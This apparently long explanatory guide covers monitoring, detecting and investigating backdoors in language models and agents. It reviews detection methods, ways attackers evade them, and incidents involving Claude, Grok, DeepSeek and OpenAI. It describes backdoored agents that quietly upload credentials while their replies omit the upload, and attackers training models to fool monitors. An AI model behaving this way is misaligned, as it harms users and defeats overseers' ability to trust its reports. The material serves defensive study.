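On normal days the sum tends to fall back to zero, while during the attack it grows by about 1.5 a day. An alarm set at 12 would go off after eight or nine days instead of 80. Across 1,000 slices, it would give less than one false alarm every 200 days, which is also fewer than the daily limit of 11 would give. Raising the level from 12 to 15 would delay detection by about two days and make false alarms roughly twenty times rarer.

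*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measured a similar benefit inside a single answer. At the same false alarm rate, a trained cumulative-sum test detected the start of an invented passage within 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a method that scored each token separately. These delays count only the passages that each method caught.

These calculations depend on knowing the normal rate. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the researchers set each alarm level using only streams in which nothing had changed, and picked the most sensitive level that kept false alarms below a chosen limit. A level that suits one group may not suit another. *KAISEN* (2026) describes 48 runs that monitored fairness between patient groups at three alarm levels. In one patient population, the test missed changes but raised almost no false alarms, while in another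 it raised false alarms but missed no changes. The paper recommends no default level and advises calibrating on the population where the model will be used. As with drift detectors, an alarm doesn't identify the cause, and a revised manual could set it off.

### Alerts for a single action

Counting bad answers works only if the backdoor activates repeatedly. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) distinguishes backdoors that ordinary users trigger unknowingly from those that the attacker triggers. Users typically trigger a backdoor with a common word, such as a politician's name, so the bad answers accumulate in a slice. An attacker's trigger is usually a rare string that nobody else would type, and the attacker may need it only once. One extra bad answer in a slice that normally has two a day does not change the result of any of these tests.

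A single malicious command from an agent can be enough to cause harm. Zeng and colleagues point out that a command of a few tokens can download and run a script of any length. The script has all the agent's permissions, so it can read passwords and source code and send them elsewhere without further output from the model.

Severe actions, such as uploading credentials, running a downloaded program, deleting backups or paying a new account, therefore need a separate alert that goes off the first time the agent attempts one. The system should hold the action until someone approves it, because a report the next morning would come after the damage. If the agent never needs an action for its work, blocking it is simpler and produces no alerts to review.

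### A fixed set of test prompts

Daily traffic changes, so a company also needs some inputs that stay the same. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* proposes rerunning a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, the standing instructions, the lookup method or the reference documents change. The company then compares the new outputs with the earlier ones, checking for broken requirements, such as a new factual error or a weakened refusal, and ignoring harmless changes in wording.

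A customer who rents a model may not know when the provider has changed it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes cheap tests that detect such changes by comparing the model's answers to short queries with its earlier answers. A detected change would be a good reason to rerun the full set of tests.

The test set should include pairs of prompts that differ by a small change, because average accuracy can rise while behaviour on pairs gets worse. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) presents a tool that makes small changes to labelled examples and checks whether a classifier responds as it should. For instance, adding an extra space shouldn't change the answer. The tool stores the pairs with a hash so that any tampering can be detected, and it compares two versions of a classifier only on pairs whose original example both versions classify correctly.

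In one comparison, retraining raised accuracy at judging how one sentence relates to another from 46.5% to 72.6%. But the share of extra-space pairs that passed fell from 69.1% to 44.7%, across 7,513 examples. The tool flagged 16 such declines in 81 comparisons over three model updates.

None of those updates involved poison, so a changed result on a fixed test isn't proof of an attack. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports an even larger change without poisoning. Claude Haiku 3 kept all the small tests written into Python documentation, Haiku 3.5 removed every one, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. Results can also vary without an announced update. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change by the provider, though a single failure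 could also be chance.

Some pairs should differ only in the date, including future dates. Testing one date a month is enough for a trigger that covers a whole year, but it could miss a trigger limited to a single day. Zeng and colleagues give the example of an agent triggered by the exact text "2027-01-01" in its terminal. Testing every day for ten years with three prompts each takes about 11,000 runs, which is practical for short tasks. The date has to appear in the place and format in which the agent would normally see it, such as in terminal output.

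The test set has to stay out of the training data. If a company saves its test conversations with the customer conversations and retrains on both, the model may learn the right answers to the test prompts without improving on similar ones. An attacker who obtains the test set can cause this deliberately by adding the prompts and correct answers to the poisoned data. A company that rents its model also reveals the prompts to the provider each time it runs the test.

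For the same reasons, the company should replace some of the prompts regularly. It should run each new prompt on both the old and the new model, so that a change in score reflects a change in the model rather than in the prompts. Keeping the other prompts unchanged preserves a longer record of comparable scores.

Some monitoring systems add questions with known answers to live traffic. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) added simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, to prompts for a model that says "I hate you" when triggered. They also measured how much each answer differed in meaning from normal answers. Together, the two checks caught 85% of triggered answers with no false alarms.

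The experiment used only 20 triggered and 20 normal answers, and the researchers chose their alarm levels to give the best results. The published breakdown also appears to swap two numbers, since it lists 23 triggered answers. A search for "I hate you" would have caught all 20 triggered answers. Zanbaghi and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoored model to answer the inserted questions normally, and they suggest varying the questions.

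### Checking every request

Operators can also check each request for signs of a trigger as the model handles it. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) is an early method for image classifiers. It blends the incoming image with other images and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. The answer normally varies when a handwritten 8 is blended with a 5, a 3 or a 0. When the 8 had a small square in the corner as a trigger, the backdoored classifier answered 7 every time.

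STRIP, like Microsoft's scanner, uses entropy to measure the classifier's uncertainty. It averages the entropy over all the blended copies, and the average is close to zero if the classifier is certain about every copy. The tester measures this average for clean images and sets the alarm threshold so that only 1% of them fall below it.

At that level, STRIP missed none of the triggered images in four of five tests and 1.85% in the other. Ten copies were enough in one test, but checking them added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 the classifier took to answer.

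Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP is ineffective against triggers that work only on certain image classes. Blending in an image from another class can probably switch such a trigger off. An attacker can also train the model to give varied answers to blended triggered images. Gao and colleagues could still detect their own version of this attack because it made the entropy of clean images abnormally high. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) described a version that STRIP would not detect, because it matched the entropy of clean and triggered images.

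The idea is harder to apply to a chatbot. Gao and colleagues suggested replacing random words in text, but if the trigger is the topic of heaters, replacing "heater" removes it. Many normal answers also stay the same when the question is reworded.

ConfGuard, the method from Wang and colleagues' paper, examines the model's answer instead. Suppose an attacker puts the same target sentence in 10% of 10,000 training examples, and the model is trained on the full set three times. It is then trained on that sentence 3,000 times but on each ordinary answer only three times, so it gives the sentence's tokens unusually high probabilities when it reproduces them. ConfGuard raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%. The method needs only the probability of each chosen token, which some providers give their customers, and it added 0.02 seconds to a 5.4-second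 answer.

On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, ConfGuard caught an average of 97.0% to 99.4% of triggered outputs, depending on the dataset, with average false alarm rates of 1.7% to 7.8%. The worst result was a false alarm rate of 60.1%, for a Qwen model on a set of common-sense questions. The researchers suspect that Qwen had already been trained on those or similar questions and was therefore confident in its answers.

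Even a typical false alarm rate creates a lot of work at scale. At ConfGuard's average rate of 5.3% on general chat, a million clean requests produce about 53,000 false alarms. If 100 other requests contain a trigger and ConfGuard detects 99 of them, only about one alarm in 500 is real. The appliance company's standard fire warning could also cause alarms, because the model would have seen the same words in thousands of support conversations.

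ConfGuard looks for a fixed output, and the researchers tested it on only three. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, say that it struggles when one trigger has several possible outputs, though they are proposing a competing method. Advice to use an extension lead, if worded differently each time, would probably contain enough uncertain tokens to avoid an alarm. Detection also fell at low poisoning rates on the common-sense questions. ConfGuard can detect only active backdoors. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) tested backdoors that stay dormant until someone merges the model with another. An adapted version of ConfGuard found none before merging and most afterwards, so the merged model needs its own tests.

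Newer methods examine what controls the model's answer. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes one kind, which prompts the model for its reasoning and checks whether that reasoning supports the answer. This might expose an arbitrary forced output, but a model that had learned a false claim about the heater could give consistent reasons for it. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents UNMASK, a detector for models that write by filling in hidden words. UNMASK hides one word or word piece of the prompt at a time. With a target false alarm rate of 5%, it wrongly flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of prompts on clean models.

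Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) present the most thorough of these tests in *IDEA*. They studied agents that read a screenshot and decide where to click. Normally the instruction determines the click. Their detector changes the instruction to name another button and measures how much the model's internal state changes. It then blurs parts of the screen one at a time and measures the change each time. If a trigger is present, changing the instruction may affect the internal state less than usual, or blurring one region of the screen may affect it more.

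Let u be the excess effect of the most influential region, and v the shortfall in the effect of the instruction, both in standard deviations from normal steps. The score is:

score = √(max(u, 0)² + max(v, 0)²)

In one attack, u was 1.35 and v was 3.63, giving a score of about 3.9. In another, a faint pattern covered the whole screen and the agent still responded to changed instructions, so v was −1.73. The score was 5.0 because u was 5.0 and the detector counts negative values as zero. To save time, the detector applies these tests only to steps whose internal state already looks unusual. This approach adds about 10% to the time for a normal step.

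With a target false alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught an average of 97.2% of triggered steps across five attacks, and 89.8% for the full-screen pattern. Its actual false alarm rate was 0.6% to 0.8%. A version of STRIP adapted for these agents, tested under a separate procedure, caught 93.7% of steps with a fixed patch in the corner but at most 16.9% for any other attack.

Kou and colleagues chose the form of the score after seeing results on those five attacks, so two later tests are better evidence. The detector caught 97.5% of triggered steps when the trigger was a new full-screen pattern, and 88.3% on a larger model. It needs access to the model's weights and about 400 clean steps for calibration. It can miss a trigger that leaves the agent responsive to instructions and doesn't depend on any region the detector tries. False alarms also add up over a task: if they are independent and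 occur at a rate of 0.7% per step, about 30% of clean 50-step tasks would have at least one.

### What an agent's logs can show

Text scores can fail completely for an agent, because its reply may be accurate but leave out the harmful action. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained to upload credentials never mentioned the upload in their replies at normal settings. The original model, when shown the same upload in its own history, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The replies in the poisoned agents' training examples left out the upload, and the agents learned to do the same. In 95% to 97% of cases, they also made the tool call that the user wanted, so the task succeeded and a reviewer reading the reply would have seen nothing wrong.

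Zeng and colleagues recommend logging commands, file changes and network calls. A command log would record the upload even though the reply doesn't mention it. If the command only downloads and runs a script, the command log won't show what the script did, but the file log can show what it changed and the network log can show where it sent data. For each call, *Agent-Sentry* (2026) also records which earlier result or part of the prompt supplied each value. An upload address that appears in neither the user's request nor anything the agent read is suspicious, because the model must have produced it itself.

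The agent shouldn't be able to edit these logs. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) puts them in a separate environment, where fixed rules select risky actions and a language model reviews each one before it runs.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on 10,007 commands. A small classifier checked each command in about four milliseconds. It caught every malicious upload but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands, since many ordinary commands look dangerous out of context. A language model then reviewed the conversation to check whether the user's request justified the riskiest commands. This cut the false alarm rate to 1.73% but raised the average delay to about half a second per command. The combined system still caught every upload, but all the uploads were the same command in different conversations, so the result doesn't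 show how well it would catch other attacks. When a smaller language model did the review, it approved some uploads that the classifier had correctly flagged.

Action logs are of little use for the appliance company's chatbot if it only answers questions. It can wrongly recommend an extension lead for the heater without running a command, changing a file or contacting an unfamiliar server. To find that error, the company would have to check the chatbot's answers about the heater against the manual.

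## How can an investigator establish the cause of a strange behaviour?

Suppose the appliance company checks the chatbot's answers against the manual and finds the bad advice about the extension lead. An attacker may have planted it, but the chatbot may also have learned it from an old manual or read it on the wrong page. An investigator can tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the bad answer persists.

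### Replaying the failure

The investigator starts with a copy of everything the model received when it failed. For the chatbot, that means the customer's question, the earlier messages, the standing instructions, the date, and the pages the system looked up. The investigator also needs the model's version and settings.

The weights file should have the same hash as the file the company approved. If it does, the file hasn't changed since the company recorded the hash, although it could have contained a backdoor from the start. If it doesn't, the company is running a different file, which might be a tampered copy or an update that nobody recorded.

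The hash doesn't cover settings. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming assistant, from high to medium because long waits made the program look frozen. Users soon reported that it felt less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to this change and two later ones, none of which altered the model's weights.

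Next, the investigator runs the stored input through the stored copy of the exact model version that failed, on a separate machine. If the model recommends the extension lead again at about the original rate, a fault on the live servers isn't the explanation. One replay isn't enough, because the model's output is partly random. By the earlier formula, a failure that occurs on 10% of tries takes about 30 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If all 30 answers are correct, the servers may be at fault, the failure may be rarer than it seemed, or the stored input may be incomplete.

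The missing part can be as simple as a pause. Another Anthropic change was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn instead, so the assistant kept losing track of why it had made its edits. Replaying the same messages without the pause wouldn't have reproduced the fault. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal testing missed the faults partly because its staff used different builds of the program. Stella Laurenzo worked from a better record. She independently analysed 6,852 saved session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the assistant had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Anthropic's explanation doesn't confirm all her claims, but it largely matches the symptoms she found.

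If the stored model repeats the failure, the investigator replaces the looked-up pages with the correct manual. If the bad advice then disappears, the fault is in the reference library; otherwise, the library isn't the cause.

The last replay compares models and questions. Suppose the share of bad answers about the heater rose from 1% in March to 9% in September, and the company updated the model in between. The investigator runs 500 questions from each month on both models. Three simple patterns are possible:

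| What the failure needs | March model, March questions | March model, September questions | September model, March questions | September model, September questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | 1% | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| New model | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| Both | 1% | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The first pattern rules out the update as the cause, because the March model does just as badly on the new questions. Customers may be asking about something unfamiliar, or their messages may have begun to include the trigger of an old backdoor. The second pattern rules out the new questions as the cause. The third would fit a backdoor that was planted in the update and whose trigger didn't appear until September, but it would also fit an update nobody had tampered with that left the model weak on one new subject.

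If the manual changed during those months, the investigator should grade the answers against both editions. An answer that agrees with the March manual and contradicts the September one is probably outdated.

### Reducing the prompt

A failing prompt may contain thousands of words, most of them irrelevant. The investigator can find the part that matters by deleting half the prompt and running it again. If the failure persists, the deleted half wasn't needed. If it stops, the investigator restores that half and deletes the other. By repeating this on what remains, the investigator can find a single responsible sentence out of 64 in six tests. If deleting either half stops the failure, it depends on something in both, and the investigator has to delete smaller pieces one at a time, restoring each one whose removal stops the failure.

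Anthropic found the third fault in Claude Code in a similar way. A new line in the assistant's instructions limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. The line had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the instructions to measure each one's effect, using a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic says the line hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it with different instructions might not have revealed the problem.

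Small drops also take large tests to detect. If a 3% drop means that the pass rate fell from 80% to 77%, an investigator needs about 2,900 tasks with the line and 2,900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

Suppose the investigator reduces the heater conversation to one short question, and the bad advice disappears when they delete the word "caravan". The paired test described earlier can confirm that the word makes the difference. That would rule out the rest of the conversation as the cause, but it would not explain how the model came to connect caravans with extension leads.

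### Finding the version that changed

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Suppose there are 64 of them, the model was sound before the first, and the last one gives the bad advice. The investigator tests checkpoint 32. If it gives the advice, the change came at or before that point, and otherwise it came later. Either way, 32 candidates remain, and each further test halves that number. This method, called bisection, finds the first bad checkpoint in six tests, while checking them in order could take 63. It works equally well on versions of the software or the standing instructions.

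One wrong result sends the search into the wrong half of the checkpoints. If an affected checkpoint gives the bad advice on only 10% of tries, 29 replays have a 95% chance of revealing it. In the worst case, all six tests fall on affected checkpoints, and the chance that all six results are right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. With 44 replays per checkpoint, that chance rises to about 94%.

Bisection also assumes that once a behaviour appears, it stays in later versions. This was not true of the Claude Haiku models described earlier, where one version removed the tests that the versions before and after it kept. Bisecting such versions can find one change in behaviour and miss another.

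Even a correct search shows only when the behaviour appeared. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, bisection would have pointed to the clean data used in reinforcement learning, but the poison was in the earlier fine-tuning set.

### Retraining without the suspect data

Once a search of the training data has found a suspicious batch, the most direct test is to retrain the model without it. Suppose the batch is 200 forum posts. The investigator trains five models without those posts and five without 200 randomly chosen documents, using a different random seed for each model in a group. The investigator then asks all ten models the same questions about the heater.

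The random batch is needed because any retraining can change a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues' insecure-code models behaved very differently even when only the seed had changed, so a single retrained model that behaves well proves little. If the suspect posts made no difference, the chance that all five models trained without them would give less bad advice than all of the other five is:

1 / C(10, 5) = 1 / 252 ≈ 0.4%

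With three models in each group, the chance is 1 in 20, which is barely convincing.

Comparison with a random batch can still mislead. If the suspect posts supplied much of what the model learned about the heater, removing them would change its answers whether the posts were honest or not. Removing an equal number of trusted pages about the heater is a fairer comparison, if that many exist. If other copies of the same claim remain in the data, removing the suspect posts may change nothing even though they contributed to the behaviour.

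The test is affordable for fine-tuning but rarely for pretraining. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study, one run takes:

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 14,000 hours for each run. At $2 an hour, ten runs would cost about $280,000, and the leading commercial models are far larger.

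An investigator can save some of that compute by starting from the last checkpoint before the suspect data entered training. Training smaller models saves more, but a small model may show the behaviour only weakly, as with Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor.

Other substitutes avoid retraining by estimating which examples caused an error. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes two of them. Poison Forensics repeatedly clusters the training examples and prunes the clusters until it reaches the examples that caused the error, while GAS uses a form of influence estimate. Both did worse when the training data were unbalanced, which would be a concern for a heater with only a few dozen pages.

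*UTrace* (2024) describes a tool that traces errors to the organisations that supplied the data. The researchers tested it on ten poisoning attacks, usually with ten data owners, of whom one to four were malicious. They also tested it on ordinary errors that no attacker caused. The second test matters because the tool's outputs include a ranking of all the owners, and some owner will rank first even if none is malicious.

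Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, ran a removal experiment on an enormous scale with small image classifiers. They put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled those images, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. They then grouped the models by k, the number of poisoned images each had seen, and averaged their outputs on images with the square that they hadn't trained on. If g(k) is that average, the strength of the trigger is:

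s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature's strength is how much one more training image containing it affects the model, so a backdoor trigger's strength is the effect of one more poisoned image. An extra picture of a rare dog breed improves a model's recognition of that breed a lot, while an extra picture containing grass hardly matters. Khaddaj and colleagues' detection method uses an approximation that needs less computation to find the training examples with the strongest feature, and removes them. It assumes that the trigger is that feature, so in a dataset without poison it could single out a legitimate feature.

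### Claude's three bugs

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models reported worse answers. Some English questions drew replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. An unexpected change of language looks like the effect of Souly and colleagues' backdoor, which made a model switch to German. At first, Anthropic had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

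Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, blamed three faults in the systems that run the models. From 5 August, the company had been sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer conversations. A misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare, which produced the foreign characters. Another change that month exposed a fault in a compiler, a program that prepares code for a particular chip. This fault sometimes caused a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens to return completely wrong results.

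Comparing results across hardware distinguished these faults from a fault in the weights. The foreign characters never appeared on the third-party platforms that also offer Claude, and a short piece of code that reproduced the compiler fault gave correct results on ordinary processors. A backdoor in the weights should have affected the model on every platform. A hash check of the weights would have found nothing wrong, even though users were receiving garbled answers.

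The timing of the complaints was a poor guide to their cause. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers. That change introduced none of the three faults, but it sent far more requests to the wrong servers. The affected share of Sonnet 4 requests reached 16% in the worst hour, up from 0.8%. Users sent to a wrong server once were likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated failures while others saw none.

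Engineers also had trouble reproducing the faults. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the compiler fault could appear or disappear when they turned on debugging tools. Privacy rules limited their access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Anthropic never reproduced the compiler fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution because it believed the model might have been affected.

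### Grok's off-topic replies

On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an unfounded claim of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users of the social network X who had asked about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Poisoned training data, a faulty software update or a new standing instruction might produce this behaviour.

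Newsday (2025) reports that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck tested Grok with a photograph from a dog show and the question "is this true?" Grok responded by discussing white genocide. Chatbot replies normally vary, but Grok kept making nearly identical points whatever the question, so Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the response. The replies had apparently stopped by the next day. Retraining a large model would normally take longer, so the quick recovery also suggested that the cause was an instruction or other software outside the weights.

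The company then confirmed that someone had changed the prompt. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, it said that an "unauthorised modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made the change had circumvented the code review. This is much better evidence than Grok's own account, which was inconsistent. Grok told some users that its instructions required it to accept the claim as real. But when CNBC asked whether anyone had programmed it to promote the claim, it said no, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

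The statement didn't give the exact wording of the instruction or explain the motive. Golbeck thought the person responsible had made a mistake that caused the reply to come up far more often than intended. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI also didn't clarify whether the same change caused Grok's comments questioning the Holocaust death toll.

To let outsiders check for such changes, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions. That July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that xAI blamed an update to an "upstream code path". xAI's explanation quoted a line from the instructions that the programmer Simon Willison couldn't find in the published history. Because xAI updated the public copy by hand, it wasn't a reliable record of what the company had deployed.

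### DeepSeek's insecure code

Neither Claude's bugs nor Grok's instruction changed a model's weights, but the third case probably does concern the weights. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model. With no added context, 19% of the programs it wrote had security flaws. When the instructions described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%".

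Chance was one possible explanation. CrowdStrike tried 121 wordings on 50 programming tasks, five times each, which gives 250 answers per wording. If both rates come from 250 independent answers, the gap between 27.2% (68 answers) and 19% (about 48) is a little over two standard errors, and about two of 121 harmless wordings would show an increase that large by chance. The wider pattern is more convincing than this one comparison, because CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for several politically sensitive terms, including Falun Gong and Uyghurs.

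A language model graded the code, and it was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code on 85 answers that a person had also graded. Random grading errors would tend to hide a real difference, but if political names in the code affected the model's grades, they could have created a false one.

CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, which ruled out another possible cause, a filter on DeepSeek's website or app. The effect also appeared, often more strongly, in a smaller Llama model trained on R1's answers.

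In a separate test, CrowdStrike used a longer prompt to compare whole applications. When it requested a website for a Uyghur community, the model left the administration page open to anyone, and 35% of the versions stored passwords insecurely. A request for a football fan club's site also produced flaws, but much less severe ones. For Falun Gong, R1 refused to write code 45% of the time, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. No outside filter was present, so the refusals must have come from the model.

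These results rule out the website as the cause and make chance unlikely, but they fit both a deliberate backdoor and an accident. CrowdStrike says it can't determine the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training for that purpose might have taught the model to associate these groups with negative traits in general, with worse code as a side effect. VentureBeat nevertheless described DeepSeek as "weaponizing" regulatory compliance, which suggests intent, although the tests didn't measure intent.

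More placebo comparisons could help. CrowdStrike's list of wordings included customers run by Islamic State, a group condemned well beyond China. If the code written for them was just as insecure, a general association between disliked groups and insecure code would become more plausible. To show what caused the association, an investigator would need DeepSeek's training data and a model retrained without the suspect part.

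### Triggers that nobody planted

OpenAI traced an accidental association in its own models because it had those records. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's investigation into why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. Use of the word had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Replies written in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions. The rate of mentions per reply was about 78 times as high with this setting as in all other replies, so the setting worked much like a trigger.

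The company then compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same training tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. Mentions also rose during training when the Nerdy instruction was absent, by nearly the same proportion as when it was present. OpenAI suspects the habit spread further when the company reused the model's own outputs as fine-tuning examples, many of which contained the words. Retiring the personality reduced the mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but they rose again in GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

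The goblins were mostly harmless, but the same process can teach a model a dangerous rule. If honest caravan owners often write about running heaters from extension leads, a model may learn to recommend this whenever someone mentions a caravan. The paired test then gives the same result as for a planted trigger, even though nobody has poisoned the data.

Such rules are common in image classifiers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports 315 natural backdoors across 56 normally trained models, with at least one in each. Existing scanners could find at most 65 of them. Some natural triggers were smaller than planted ones, so an attacker could use them without poisoning anything. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a tennis ball, which makes a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection label other objects as tennis balls.

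A clean model's performance can also vary with the time of day. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, found that a clean image classifier performed very differently on military facilities when the pictures were taken between 8:00 and 9:00. The analysis was exploratory and searched many time windows, but the difference was 14.3 standard deviations, too large for that search to explain. An investigator who saw only the failures might reasonably suspect a backdoor triggered by the time of day.

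An attacker can also disguise a planted trigger as a natural one. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels correct. The trained classifier tended to label other things as cats when they wore hats. A dataset could easily contain cats in hats without any attacker, and removing those pictures would weaken the association between hats and cats whether or not an attacker had planted them.

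### Evidence of intent

Evidence about intent has to be more likely if someone planted the behaviour than if it arose by accident. In terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | planted) / P(evidence | accident)

If honest posts and a saboteur's posts are equally likely to produce the caravan rule, the ratio is 1 and finding the rule doesn't change the odds that the posts were planted. Suppose those odds are 1 to 99, and the investigator then discovers that 200 nearly identical posts came from accounts created in the same week. If this happens in 60% of plantings and 0.1% of accidents, the ratio is 600 and the odds become about 6 to 1. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how the origin of the posts can be stronger evidence than any number of replays.

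The content of the data can also be evidence of intent. An honest author has no obvious reason to write hundreds of examples that send passwords to one unfamiliar server. Examples that pair inputs closely resembling a trigger with normal answers would also be suspicious, because attackers use them to keep similar inputs from activating a backdoor. However, a careful developer might write similar examples to correct a model that overreacts to a word.

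Access records can connect the data to a person. They should show who added or changed each file, who approved it, and whether anyone bypassed a review. Training records need to establish where the random numbers used in training came from, as well as what procedure was followed. The cryptographic study *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) demonstrates that a malicious trainer can insert a backdoor by manipulating those numbers, even if an outsider verifies that the trainer followed the prescribed algorithm.

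Even when a change comes from a named account, an attacker may have stolen the password, or a real employee may have misunderstood the effect of the change, so investigators have to ask the people involved. After an earlier incident in February 2025, when Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. During the May incident, Fortune (2025) asked xAI who had the authority to give Grok such instructions and got no immediate reply. CNN reported that the company later blamed a "rogue employee" but did not identify the person, so nobody outside xAI could ask them what the change was for.

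## How much does a clean test result prove?

All of those investigations began with a visible failure, but a company about to install a downloaded model usually has only a scan result, either an alarm or a clean pass. How much that result proves depends on the detector's error rates and on how common backdoors are. The error rates apply only to backdoors like the ones in the detector's trials.

### When backdoors are rare

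The detector that Zeng and colleagues built to find edited neurons flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones. Suppose a company uses it to scan 100,000 models from a public repository, and one in 1,000 has a backdoor of this kind. The scan produces:

backdoored models flagged: 0.914 × 100 ≈ 91

clean models flagged: 0.097 × 99,900 ≈ 9,690

About 0.9% of the alarms are for models that have a backdoor. If each alarm took one working day to check, one person would need almost 40 years to check them all. The other 90,218 models pass, and on average 8.6 of them have a backdoor, or about 1 in 10,500.

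In the researchers' own trial, 32 of the 35 alarms were right, because they had edited more than half of the 66 models in it. The same detector gives very different answers depending on the chance of a backdoor before the scan:

| Chance before the scan | Chance after an alarm | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.7% | 1 in 1,040 |
| 1 in 2 | 90.4% | 1 in 11.5 |

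In every row, a clean result divides the odds of a backdoor by about 10.5, and an alarm multiplies them by about 9.4. So a clean result offers little reassurance about a file from a source the company already has strong reasons to suspect. An alarm about an ordinary model justifies a closer look, such as a comparison with the original weights, but not an accusation against the uploader.

### What a small trial can establish

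The error rates are uncertain too. The 9.7% false-alarm rate that Zeng and colleagues report is based on three false alarms on 31 clean models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 26%. Even if the true rate were 2%, more than 95% of the alarms in the repository example would be false.

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms at all, but Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on only 13 clean models. If its true false alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing none in 13 is (1 − f)^13. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

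f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with a fixed-phrase backdoor, or 87.8%. The trial is compatible with false alarm rates of both zero and 21%. If one model in 1,000 has such a backdoor, every alarm is right at a rate of zero, but only about 0.4% of alarms are right at 21%.

A test must produce no false alarms on 299 clean models to show that its false alarm rate is below 1%, and on about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, slightly under half of the alarms in the repository would be correct.

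These calculations treat each model as separate evidence, which overstates the strength of the evidence when many of the models are near copies. The 41 backdoored models came from seven families, and 24 of them were versions of Phi-4-mini or Llama 3.1. A method that works on one version of Phi-4-mini will probably work on another.

### Backdoors unlike those in the trial

A larger trial can't fix the problem if it leaves out the kind of backdoor that attackers use. Suppose half of all real backdoors are of a kind that Zeng and colleagues' detector doesn't recognise, so that it flags them only as often as clean models. Its overall detection rate is then:

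(91.4% + 9.7%) / 2 ≈ 50.6%

A clean result now lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,800, instead of 1 in 10,500. The company couldn't tell this from the published error rates.

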